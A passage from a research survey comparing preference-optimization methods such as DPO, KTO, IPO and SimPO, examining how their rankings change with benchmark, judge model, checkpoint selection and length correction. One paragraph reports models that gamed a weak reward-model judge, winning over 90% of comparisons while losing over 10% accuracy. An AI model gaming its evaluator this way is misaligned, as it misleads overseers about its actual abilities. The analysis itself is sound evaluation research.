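When training starts from the instruction-tuned model, CPO beats DPO by 4.9 points on GSM8K but scores 11.1 points lower on ARC. If the choice of test questions is the only source of random variation, these gaps are about 2.6 and 5.5 standard errors, so both would probably recur if the same two models answered new questions of the same kind.

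New training runs might not give the same result. When Li repeated training at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds, GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO and 1.6 for CPO. If the Mistral runs varied as much, CPO's lead on GSM8K would be about 1.5 standard errors, while its deficit on ARC would still be more than 3. CPO also came last on ARC when trained from the other two starting models. Its weakness on ARC is therefore fairly well established, but its strength on GSM8K is still uncertain.

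The ranking of DPO and IPO also reverses between tasks, but which task favors IPO depends on the starting model. When training starts from an SFT model, IPO is slightly ahead of DPO on GSM8K (arithmetic) and 2 points behind on ARC (science questions). When it starts from the pretrained model, IPO is 16.2 points behind on GSM8K and 4.2 points ahead on ARC.

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods, but their results don't fully support this. When training starts from the SFT model, KTO has the highest score of the four methods on only 8 of the 12 tests with answer keys. The paper gives DPO's average over seven reasoning tests as 65.64, but the seven scores average 68.29, which reduces KTO's lead over DPO from 3.2 points to 0.5. When training starts from the instruction-tuned model, IPO has the best MT-Bench score, 7.60 against 7.51 for KTO. All four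 methods also shared one learning rate and one value of $\beta$, so the comparison may favour whichever method those settings suit best.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, put much more effort into tuning. They compared seventeen methods, or eighteen if the two versions of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, are counted separately. They tried three values for each of three settings per method, in more than 3,500 training runs of Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and responding to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts (H/H).

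The training reward came from a reward model or, for TL;DR only, from a rule that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. Spangher and colleagues calculated win rates only for training with the reward model, so these figures cannot show whether the rule would have changed the order. Each win rate is the share of 200 prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's. The table gives eight of the methods, with two Gemma reward models as judges:

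| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | H/H, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | H/H, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| GPO | 61% | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 52% | 56% | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE with baseline subtracts an expected reward to make training less noisy. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. GPO (general preference optimization) is a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO.

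GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline stay in the top five on both tasks with both judges. DQN, which learns to predict the long-term reward of each choice, is always last. Over all eighteen methods, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about 0.65 with the 2B judge, so much of the order carries over.

IPO changes the most between tasks. With the 7B judge, it falls from a tie for second place on TL;DR to thirteenth on H/H. Its 18-point drop is about 3.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the particular prompts sampled, even allowing for its being the largest of eighteen changes.

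However, Spangher and colleagues trained separate models and selected each method's settings separately for each task, so the task was not the only thing that changed. For H/H, they selected an IPO run with ten times the learning rate of the TL;DR run and with IPO's own regularization weight set to zero. They first filtered runs by reward and ROUGE, and they warn that some models earned high rewards while collapsing into repetitive output. IPO may have done badly on H/H because the selected run was poor, not because the method is unsuited to such prompts.

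Spangher and colleagues also found that DPO beat PPO by 11 points on TL;DR and 10 on H/H with the 7B judge. They report that earlier work in the Tulu series, including a 2024 comparison by Ivison and others, had found PPO slightly ahead on several benchmarks. Among the Llama summarizers tested by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO was 45.6 points ahead of PPO on Reddit posts but 1.6 behind on news. The results may differ partly because Spangher and colleagues used an online form of DPO that collects new preferences during training, while Karouzos and colleagues used the standard offline form. These comparisons show no domain where either method reliably wins.

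### One test, several orders

If differences between tasks were the main reason that rankings change, studies that use the same test should agree. On GSM8K, they do not. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, trained the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2 model on GSM8K's training problems. The preferred answers were correct solution steps, and the rejected ones were the same steps with the digits replaced at random. DPO came first, ahead of IPO, ORPO and KTO. Four sets of GSM8K results, in percent, cover DPO, IPO and KTO:

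| Model | Preference pairs | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2, 11B | GSM8K steps with corrupted digits | 58.9 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | The model's own GSM8K answers | 49.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | The model's own GSM8K answers | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, 7B, after SFT | General chat answers | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.7 |

Each of the three methods comes first at least once. The Qwen results are from Li, with the 1.5B row taken from a separate five-seed test of 20 DPO variants, and the Mistral row is from Saeidi and colleagues. ORPO's position relative to DPO also changes. It scored 55.4% with Falcon2, 3.5 points below DPO, but its mean of 53.9% with the 1.5B Qwen model was the highest of all 20 variants and 4.1 points above DPO.

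Chance may explain some of these differences. DPO's lead over IPO with Falcon2 is about 1.3 standard errors, and ORPO's lead over DPO with Qwen is not significant once Li corrects for the number of comparisons. Differences in training could also change the order. Lahlou and colleagues tuned each method separately, whereas Li used published default settings for the 20 variants. The rejected answers also differed. A corrupted digit leaves the wording of a step intact, so the model learns mainly from the numbers, while two answers that a model writes itself can differ in wording, length and format.

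Papers sometimes misreport this disagreement. Lahlou and colleagues write that their result confirms an observation by Saeidi and colleagues that DPO outperforms its variants. But Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO is best, and in their results KTO beats DPO on GSM8K for all three starting models.

Model size may also matter. Li's ranking of the five offline methods, including SFT, almost reverses from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with SFT falling from first to last and SimPO rising from last to first. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. That could also explain the change, but LoRA and full training gave similar scores at 3 billion parameters, so size is the likelier cause.

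Part of SimPO's rise comes from how the test is scored. Li's main results use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Flexible matching also accepts a number from looser text. For the 7B models, the two rules give these accuracies:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
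| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible matching, SimPO drops to fourth, 4.0 points behind DPO and 0.7 ahead of SFT. If the models' errors were unrelated, this 4.0-point lead would be about 2.8 standard errors, and SimPO's lead over DPO under strict matching would be 1.4. SFT is last under both rules, so its fall from first place does not depend on the matching rule.

SimPO scores lower under the more flexible rule, which may seem odd. Li interprets the gap as a sign that SimPO's answers are unusually well formatted. Alternatively, the model may keep writing after a correct answer, and the flexible rule may pick up a later number. If so, the strict score would be the fairer measure of SimPO's mathematical ability. Reading a sample of the outputs would show which explanation is right.

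At 1.5 billion parameters, the strict and flexible scoring rules agree to within 1.4 points and rank the five offline methods identically, so formatting does not explain the spread between the methods on GSM8K. At 3 billion, whether training appears to help depends on the scoring rule. SFT raised strict accuracy from 10.7% to 18.0% but lowered flexible accuracy from 62.9% to 44.3%. DPO shows the same pattern, scoring 16.5% under the strict rule and 42.9% under the flexible one. The strict scores alone suggest that both methods improved the model's mathematics, but the flexible scores suggest that the model learned some of the answer format and gave nearly a third fewer correct answers.

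## Do chat benchmarks and tests with known answers favour the same method?

Chat benchmarks and tests with answer keys sometimes rank alignment methods in nearly opposite orders. In the best-known comparison, though, one mathematics test causes much of the disagreement. A later study that retrained models with the same methods found moderate agreement between the two kinds of test.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It uses every pair of methods and counts the pairs that both tests put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ methods,

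$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. A tied pair counts toward neither $C$ nor $D$. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs change order.

### Agreement among chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues applied nine methods to four starting models: Llama 3 and Mistral, each in a "base" version that they had put through SFT themselves and an "instruct" version that its developer had already tuned. Their scores give these values of tau between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

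| Starting model | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | Raw AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Mistral base | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral instruct | −0.14 | 0.58 |

Every method beats its starting model on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. SimPO comes first everywhere except on Arena-Hard with Mistral instruct, where CPO leads it by 22.6% to 21.0%. The order of the other methods changes more between the benchmarks. With Llama 3 base, IPO trails DPO by 3.8 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but leads it by 1.9 on Arena-Hard, although the Arena-Hard gap is small enough to be chance.

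The negative value for Mistral instruct comes mostly from the length correction. CPO is eighth of nine on the length-controlled win rate, second on the raw win rate and first on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and they suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers because it has no length penalty. When both benchmarks use raw win rates, they agree about as well as they do for Mistral base.

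MT-Bench adds little to these rankings. With Llama 3 instruct and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, five of the nine methods score 7.0. With GPT-4 as the judge, IPO leads with 8.3, and SimPO's 8.0 is below the starting model's 8.1. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks ten methods by their average MT-Bench score over four instruct models. DPO is joint third at 9.05 and SimPO is sixth at 8.98, but a gap of 0.07 is too small to justify ranking one above the other. The starting models average 8.13, so MT-Bench does separate them from the models trained further.

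SimPO's lead has not held up well in later studies, even on chat benchmarks. In *SLIME* (2026), DPO beats SimPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 4.92 to 4.22 on MT-Bench and by 11.1 to 7.6 on Arena-Hard, where the SFT model already scores 7.5. DPO also beat SimPO in every experiment in Najafi and Fyshe's *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). They caution that they used smaller models or, at 8 billion parameters, LoRA, whereas Meng and colleagues trained all the weights of models with 7 billion parameters or more. When Qu and colleagues retrained both methods at 8 billion parameters, SimPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.5 points with Llama 3 and trailed by 0.4 with Qwen 3. Even when two chat benchmarks agree on one set of trained models, the result can fail to hold for another set.

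### The influence of one mathematics test

Meng and colleagues also ran their models on six tests with answer keys: GSM8K, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, a Winograd-style test of pronoun resolution, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The next table gives tau between the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 ranking and the ranking by average accuracy, with and without GSM8K:

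| Starting model | All six tests | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | −0.61 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 instruct | −0.72 | 0.39 |
| Mistral base | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.36 | 0.64 |

For the Llama models, the chat benchmarks and the six tests with known answers disagree strongly on how the methods rank, but they agree moderately if GSM8K is left out. SimPO, trained from Llama 3 base, then rises from eighth place to first on the tests with known answers. The average gives all six tests equal weight, but GSM8K affects the order far more because it spreads the methods further apart. Their scores range from 22.7% to 50.0% on GSM8K and only from 64.0% to 65.0% on MMLU.

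Four of the nine methods (ORPO, CPO and two older ranking methods, RRHF and SLiC-HF) include an SFT term in their loss, which keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer. With both Llama models, these four rank highest on GSM8K and lowest on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, which looks at first like a trade-off. Meng and colleagues suggest that the SFT term helped ORPO keep its mathematical ability, but they also list other possible reasons why the remaining methods lost accuracy, including the training data, the settings and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing.

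Qu and colleagues' results are evidence against the trade-off. With the same Llama base model and training datasets as Meng and colleagues, they found that DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 49.2% to 55.0%, while ORPO lowered it to 44.4%. In Meng and colleagues' results, ORPO beat DPO on GSM8K by 11.4 points. Across the eight methods that both teams trained, tau between the two studies is 0.57 on AlpacaEval 2 and −0.57 on GSM8K. Qu and colleagues also report that the models Meng and colleagues released gave "highly similar results" under the new protocol. If that includes GSM8K, the earlier losses came more from how the test was run than from the methods.

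Over the ten existing methods that Qu and colleagues compare, tau between AlpacaEval 2 and the average of the same kinds of test with answer keys is 0.51 for Llama 3 and 0.49 for Qwen 3. R-DPO is the main exception for Llama, ranking third on AlpacaEval 2 but last on the tests with answer keys. Its GSM8K score of 39.6% is 15.4 points below DPO's, a gap of about 8 standard errors, so new GSM8K problems would almost certainly give the same order for these two models. With Qwen 3 the gap is only 0.2 points, so the Llama result does not establish a weakness of R-DPO itself.

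### SOS-Bench

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, report the sharpest disagreement. They combined 19 existing tests, with about 152,000 prompts in all, into SOS-Bench, which has separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Every prompt has a known answer. They then compared five methods, all trained on UltraFeedback from a Llama 3 model that had been through SFT on UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations:

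| Method | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 |
| None (SFT only) | 4.4 | 41.4 | 23.2 | 47.9 |

Instruction following and world knowledge rank the methods in the same order: ORPO, KTO, R-DPO, DPO, IPO. Of the ten pairs of methods, only ORPO and KTO keep their Arena-Hard order, so tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Five methods is a small sample, but a random order would produce a tau this low only about 4% of the time. Safety is an exception, because IPO leads on it as it does on Arena-Hard, and tau between the two rankings is 0.3.

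Most of the methods' exact ranks are uncertain. The instruction-following scores have 95% intervals of about 3.5 points either way, and only 4.3 points separate first from last. The world knowledge intervals are only 0.5 points, narrow enough to put ORPO ahead of IPO but not to separate R-DPO, DPO and IPO. The best-supported reversal is between IPO and ORPO, with IPO 4.2 points ahead on Arena-Hard and 2.3 points behind on world knowledge.

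Meng and colleagues' six tests rank the same five methods, trained from Llama 3 base, in the same order as Feuer and colleagues' measure of world knowledge. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Feuer and colleagues reused published models where they could, including some from Meng and colleagues. In Qu and colleagues' retrained Llama models, tau for these five methods is 0.2 between AlpacaEval 2 and the average of the answer-key tests.

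Feuer and colleagues also measured what DPO adds to three SFT models, each trained on a different dataset:

| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the world knowledge score every time, in both cases by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin. The columns are in different units, so the large Arena-Hard gains do not by themselves show that DPO improves chat more than it harms knowledge. A modest change in style can sharply raise a win rate against a fixed comparison answer, while a one-point gain in accuracy means the model answers one more question in a hundred correctly.

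Two of the UltraChat figures are also in doubt. The safety score after DPO is 48.5 in this analysis but 46.8 in the comparison of methods, where 48.5 is IPO's score. With the lower figure, DPO lowers the safety score by 1.1 points instead of raising it by 0.6. The SFT model's Arena-Hard score is 9.2 in this analysis but 4.4 in the comparison, so DPO's gain could be 4.6 points or 9.4.

### New questions with the same judge

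Moving from Arena-Hard to SOS-Bench changes both the prompts and the scoring, so either could have reversed the order (tau of −0.8). In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues changed only the prompts. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, they replaced Arena-Hard's filtered technical questions with questions from popular non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians. This hardly changed the models' ranking. Changing the judge's instructions or the model that supplied the comparison answers had a larger effect. They conclude that the judge's scores depend little on the subject of the questions, which fits their finding that judges weigh style heavily.

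The swap is good evidence that topic doesn't strongly affect the scores of models in general. It is weaker evidence about alignment methods, because the models in the paper's judging experiments ranged from a 125-million-parameter model to several of OpenAI's GPT models. In a range that wide, a few close fine-tunes could change rank without much effect on the overall correlation.

Qu and colleagues rescored the models released by Meng and colleagues, which allows a closer comparison because the models all come from one base model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, tau between the rankings of eight methods on the old Arena-Hard prompts and the new hard prompts is 0.89, even though the comparison answers also changed. On the old prompts, tau between the 2024 scores and the GPT-4.1 scores is only 0.21, and CPO moves from last to first. Changing the questions therefore affected the ranking much less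 than changing the judge, though the answers may also have been generated differently when the judge changed. Both sets of questions are hard and mostly technical, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of changing the domain.

Meng and colleagues' raw win rates come closest to testing a change of domain alone, with the same judge and starting model. Between 2 and 8 of the 36 pairs of methods, depending on the starting model, change order between AlpacaEval 2's general requests and Arena-Hard's technical ones. In SOS-Bench, 9 of 10 pairs change order. This suggests that switching from a judge to answer keys, or from open requests to exam-like questions, affects the ranking more than the topic does.

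### Why leaderboard correlations are a poor guide

Benchmark designers often defend a new prompt set by showing that its scores correlate with those of an established leaderboard. For eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, and of 0.51 between Arena-Hard and LiveBench, a set of tests with known answers. With only eight models, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

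Even a precise and high correlation would say little about methods that share a base model. Suppose that a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a general ability, with standard deviation $\sigma_g$ across models, and an independent part specific to that benchmark, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The correlation between the benchmarks is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

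Suppose $\sigma_e$ is 3 points and scores follow a normal distribution. On a public leaderboard where ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, $r$ is 0.96 and about 9% of pairs change order between the benchmarks. Among methods trained from one base model, the standard deviation of ability might be only 2 points, in which case $r$ is 0.31 and about 40% of pairs change order.

Near ties can therefore pull the agreement between two benchmarks toward zero, but they cannot make it reliably negative. It will be reliably negative only if whatever raises the score on one benchmark tends to lower it on the other, as would happen if training for chat made a model worse at mathematics.

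### Which checkpoint represents the method?

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, and the choice of checkpoint can decide which method wins. Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, which mainly raises the combined probability of both answers in a pair, giving the preferred one more weight. They trained each method for five epochs (passes through the data) at three values of $\beta$. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2's prompts against the SFT model's answers, averaged over two judges, and the accuracy on ten tests with answer keys. The table shows the win rates, in percent, for the checkpoint with the best accuracy and for the one with the best win rate:

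| Model size | MMPO, best accuracy | DPO, best accuracy | MMPO, best win rate | DPO, best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 61.9 | 6.2 | 68.1 | 16.3 |
| 360 million | 66.5 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| 1 billion | 64.0 | 46.6 | 67.3 | 51.5 |
| 8 billion | 57.1 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

The winner changes only at 360 million parameters. At that size, DPO reached its best win rate after one epoch at the lowest $\beta$ and then declined to 53.2% by the fifth, while MMPO stayed near its peak. DPO loses 1.6 points of accuracy at the checkpoint with its best win rate. Someone willing to accept that loss would choose DPO, but would otherwise choose MMPO, since the two methods' best accuracies are almost identical (36.62% for DPO and 36.58% for MMPO).

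Picking the best win rate also favours the method whose scores vary more. Each figure in the last two columns is the highest of 15 results on the same prompts used for the comparison, so the winner's curse inflates it. Even without correcting for this, DPO's 4.3-point lead at 360 million parameters is less than 2 standard errors, while MMPO's 9.4-point lead under the other rule is about 4 standard errors.

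At 1 billion parameters, the two kinds of test favour different methods. Among the checkpoints chosen for accuracy, DPO is 1.0 point more accurate than MMPO, but its win rate is 17.5 points lower. At 8 billion parameters, DPO leads on both measures whichever rule selects the checkpoint.

Win rates and accuracy on tests with known answers can also diverge when the loss function stays the same. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing answer pairs for labelling in an online form of DPO. One picks pairs at random. The other, active selection, takes the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. When a small, weak reward model was the judge, some models trained to be harmless won more than 90% of comparisons with their SFT versions while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more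 than 10%. These models had learned to score well with the judge at the expense of other abilities.

With GPT-5 mini as the judge in the same harmlessness experiments, random selection had a higher win rate than active selection for all three models tested, but active selection preserved accuracy better in every case. Reporting only one of these measures would therefore have changed which method looked better.

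## Does the best method change with the judge?

Changing the judge can change which alignment method comes first, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. This happens only when the judges favour different methods' answers. A judge that is merely stricter lowers all the scores but leaves the order the same. When two methods have similar scores, a modest difference in what the judges reward is enough to reverse their order.

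### Strict judges and partial judges

The score $S_{mj}$ that judge $j$ gives to method $m$ can be split into four parts:

$$S_{mj} = \mu + a_m + s_j + g_{mj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the method's advantage averaged over all judges, and $s_j$ is the judge's leniency. The last part, $g_{mj}$, is the method-by-judge interaction, the extra credit that this judge gives to this method's answers. For two methods A and B, the difference is

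$$S_{Aj} - S_{Bj} = (a_A - a_B) + (g_{Aj} - g_{Bj})$$

Leniency cancels out, so only the interaction can reverse the order, and only if it outweighs the methods' average difference. In this invented example, the second judge is stricter with both methods and the third only with A:

| Judge | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Stricter with both methods | 45 | 40 | +5 |
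| Stricter with A only | 45 | 55 | −10 |

A judge's strictness can still affect the ranking indirectly, because win rates cannot fall below zero. A very strict judge pushes all the methods' win rates close together near zero, where chance can more easily reorder them.

Real judges usually differ in both ways. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, scored four models against GPT-4 Turbo's answers with three different judges. The win rates, in percent, were:

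| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Mistral Large scores every model higher than the other two judges do, and its scores exceed GPT-4 Turbo's by the most when it judges itself. All three judges rank the models in the same order, but Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude is the judge and by only 2.0 when Mistral is. A 13-point shift would reverse most of the leads between alignment methods on AlpacaEval 2.

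### Alignment methods scored by two judges

Meng and colleagues rated their models on MT-Bench's 80 questions with two judges, GPT-4 and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo. Evaluators normally reuse the stored answers for this, in which case only the judge differs. These are the average ratings, out of 10, for six methods trained from Llama 3 base:

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
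| R-DPO | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 6.6 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 6.5 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| IPO | 6.5 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| KTO | 6.3 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| ORPO | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 scores the methods about 1.2 points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo does, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods under either judge. The ranking changes because the increase varies by method, from 0.9 to 1.5 points. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 7 switch order. For example, R-DPO leads DPO by 0.1 with GPT-4 Turbo but trails it by 0.2 with GPT-4. KTO rises from fifth with GPT-4 Turbo to first with GPT-4.

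These gaps are tiny for a test of 80 questions. A gap of 0.1 is 8 rating points in total, and because the averages are rounded, the gap before rounding could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.2. If the difference between two methods' ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points from question to question, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.22. Both R-DPO gaps are smaller than that. The swap between IPO and KTO is larger, from a lead of 0.2 for IPO to a lead of 0.4 for KTO, but it is also the most extreme change among the 15 pairs.

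If GPT-4 really favoured KTO's answers over IPO's, KTO should gain more than IPO from the change of judge with all four starting models. It gains 0.6 points more with Llama 3 base, but 0.1 less with each Mistral model and the same with Llama 3 instruct. The R-DPO reversal does not recur with the other three starting models either. SimPO is the only one of the nine methods that does relatively better with GPT-4 Turbo for all four, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Among nine methods, about one would show such a consistent pattern by chance.

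Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that similar judges mostly agree. For the eight methods listed earlier, replacing the 2B Gemma reward model with the 7B one reverses the order of 3 of 28 pairs on summarization and none on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. One reversal moves GRPO from 1 point behind REINFORCE with baseline to 6 points ahead, which puts it in first place. With 200 prompts, even the 6-point lead could be due to chance. Judges from one family may also favor the same kinds of answers, which would make their agreement less informative. Qu and colleagues found far less agreement (a tau of 0.21) when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4 Turbo on Arena-Hard, although the answers being judged may also have changed.

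### What judges reward

A judge's overall verdict combines several qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. If each of two methods is better on some quality, judges that weigh these qualities differently can rank the methods in opposite orders, for the same reason that different mixes of domains can.

Feuer and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict, to estimate the weight of each criterion. Averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Style had the highest correlation, although the judges' instructions did not give it priority.

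That does not prove that style caused the verdicts. When Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, the scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. A judge that favours an answer for its accuracy may also give it a higher score for style.

Their second experiment is closer to a causal test, because they altered one model's answers and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost, with GPT-4o mini as judge:

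| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The gap between 13% and 96% overstates how much more tone affects the judge's scores than truth does, because the changes differ in size. In one published example, the false version changes a single line of a long plan for building a chatbot, while the sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. The short version also drops explanation that a reader might want. Still, the judge's prompt included an instruction not to favour longer answers, and putting an important error in every answer lowered scores only slightly.

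An alignment method can therefore score higher by changing how a model writes, without making it more accurate. Replacing the judge might not reveal the problem, because all four judges in the first experiment followed style closely, so they could agree on a ranking and share the same mistake.

### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest aspect of style to measure, and it strongly affects the scores. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

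Their length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the comparison answers. They first fit a regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified notation, the probability that the model wins on prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\big( q + \lambda \tanh(\ell_x) + c\, h_x \big)$$

The number $q$ is the model's general strength relative to the comparison model. The variable $\ell_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and $\lambda$ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term adjusts for the prompt's difficulty $h_x$, which is estimated from all the models on the leaderboard, and $c$ is the model's sensitivity to it. Dubois and colleagues then set $\ell_x$ to zero and average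 the predicted probabilities over the prompts.

For example, suppose $q = -1.2$, $\lambda = 0.8$, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. If we ignore difficulty, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Adding this to $q$ gives −0.59, which corresponds to a win rate of 36%, compared with 23% without the length term.

The correction reorders Meng and colleagues' methods. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, from the shortest average answer to the longest:

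| Method | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5% | 27.3% | +2.8 |
| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9% | 26.8% | +1.9 |
| KTO | 1,901 | 23.6% | 24.5% | +0.9 |
| RRHF | 1,927 | 24.8% | 25.3% | +0.5 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9% | 24.5% | −0.4 |
| IPO | 2,024 | 20.3% | 20.3% | 0.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 2,088 | 24.6% | 24.1% | −0.5 |
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8% | 32.1% | −2.7 |
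| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8% | 23.8% | −5.0 |

The order by raw rate is SimPO, CPO, DPO and ORPO (tied), RRHF, SLiC-HF, R-DPO, KTO, IPO. With length control, it is SimPO, R-DPO, DPO, RRHF, KTO and ORPO (tied), SLiC-HF, CPO, IPO. CPO's fall from second to eighth is a much larger change than R-DPO's climb from seventh to second, because the methods ranked third to seventh by raw rate are only 0.4 points apart.

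Controlling for length can also separate two methods that were tied. In a later experiment with Llama 3 Instruct, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and after length control it led by 53.7% to 48.2%.

Length control improves the ranking of models in general. Dubois and colleagues report that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The correction is less certain to be right for any particular pair of methods. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the comparison answers, there is no data on how good they would be at equal length. The regression then has to extrapolate. CPO's answers are on average 58% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049 characters, so its corrected score may depend heavily on the form of the regression.

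Length can also come with real improvements. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares people's preferences with raw and length-controlled win rates for GPT-4 answers written in different styles. People preferred answers written for quality to the comparison answers 66.7% of the time, and answers written for detail 61.6% of the time. The raw win rates give the same order (70.2% and 65.8%), but the length-controlled rates reverse it (49.4% and 54.1%). So the raw rate is sometimes closer to people's preferences, even though it is easier to inflate.

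### Rewording the judge's instructions

Two studies from 2026 tested how far a ranking depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Both rank language models, not training methods.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected answers from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge had to check each claim under some sets and give one overall assessment under others, and some sets gave it an expert persona. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

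The rankings changed much less than the scores, with an average tau of 0.89 between pairs of instructions. Much of the variation was in strictness, with one group of wordings raising the harmful rate for nearly every model, which has little effect on the order. Some wording changes also affected models differently. With the expert persona, moving from claim-by-claim to overall assessment raised DeepSeek's average harmful rate from 20.6% to 29.8% and lowered MiniMax M2's from 2.4% to 0.4%. DeepSeek was already the least safe and MiniMax the safest, so this widened the gap between them without changing their order.

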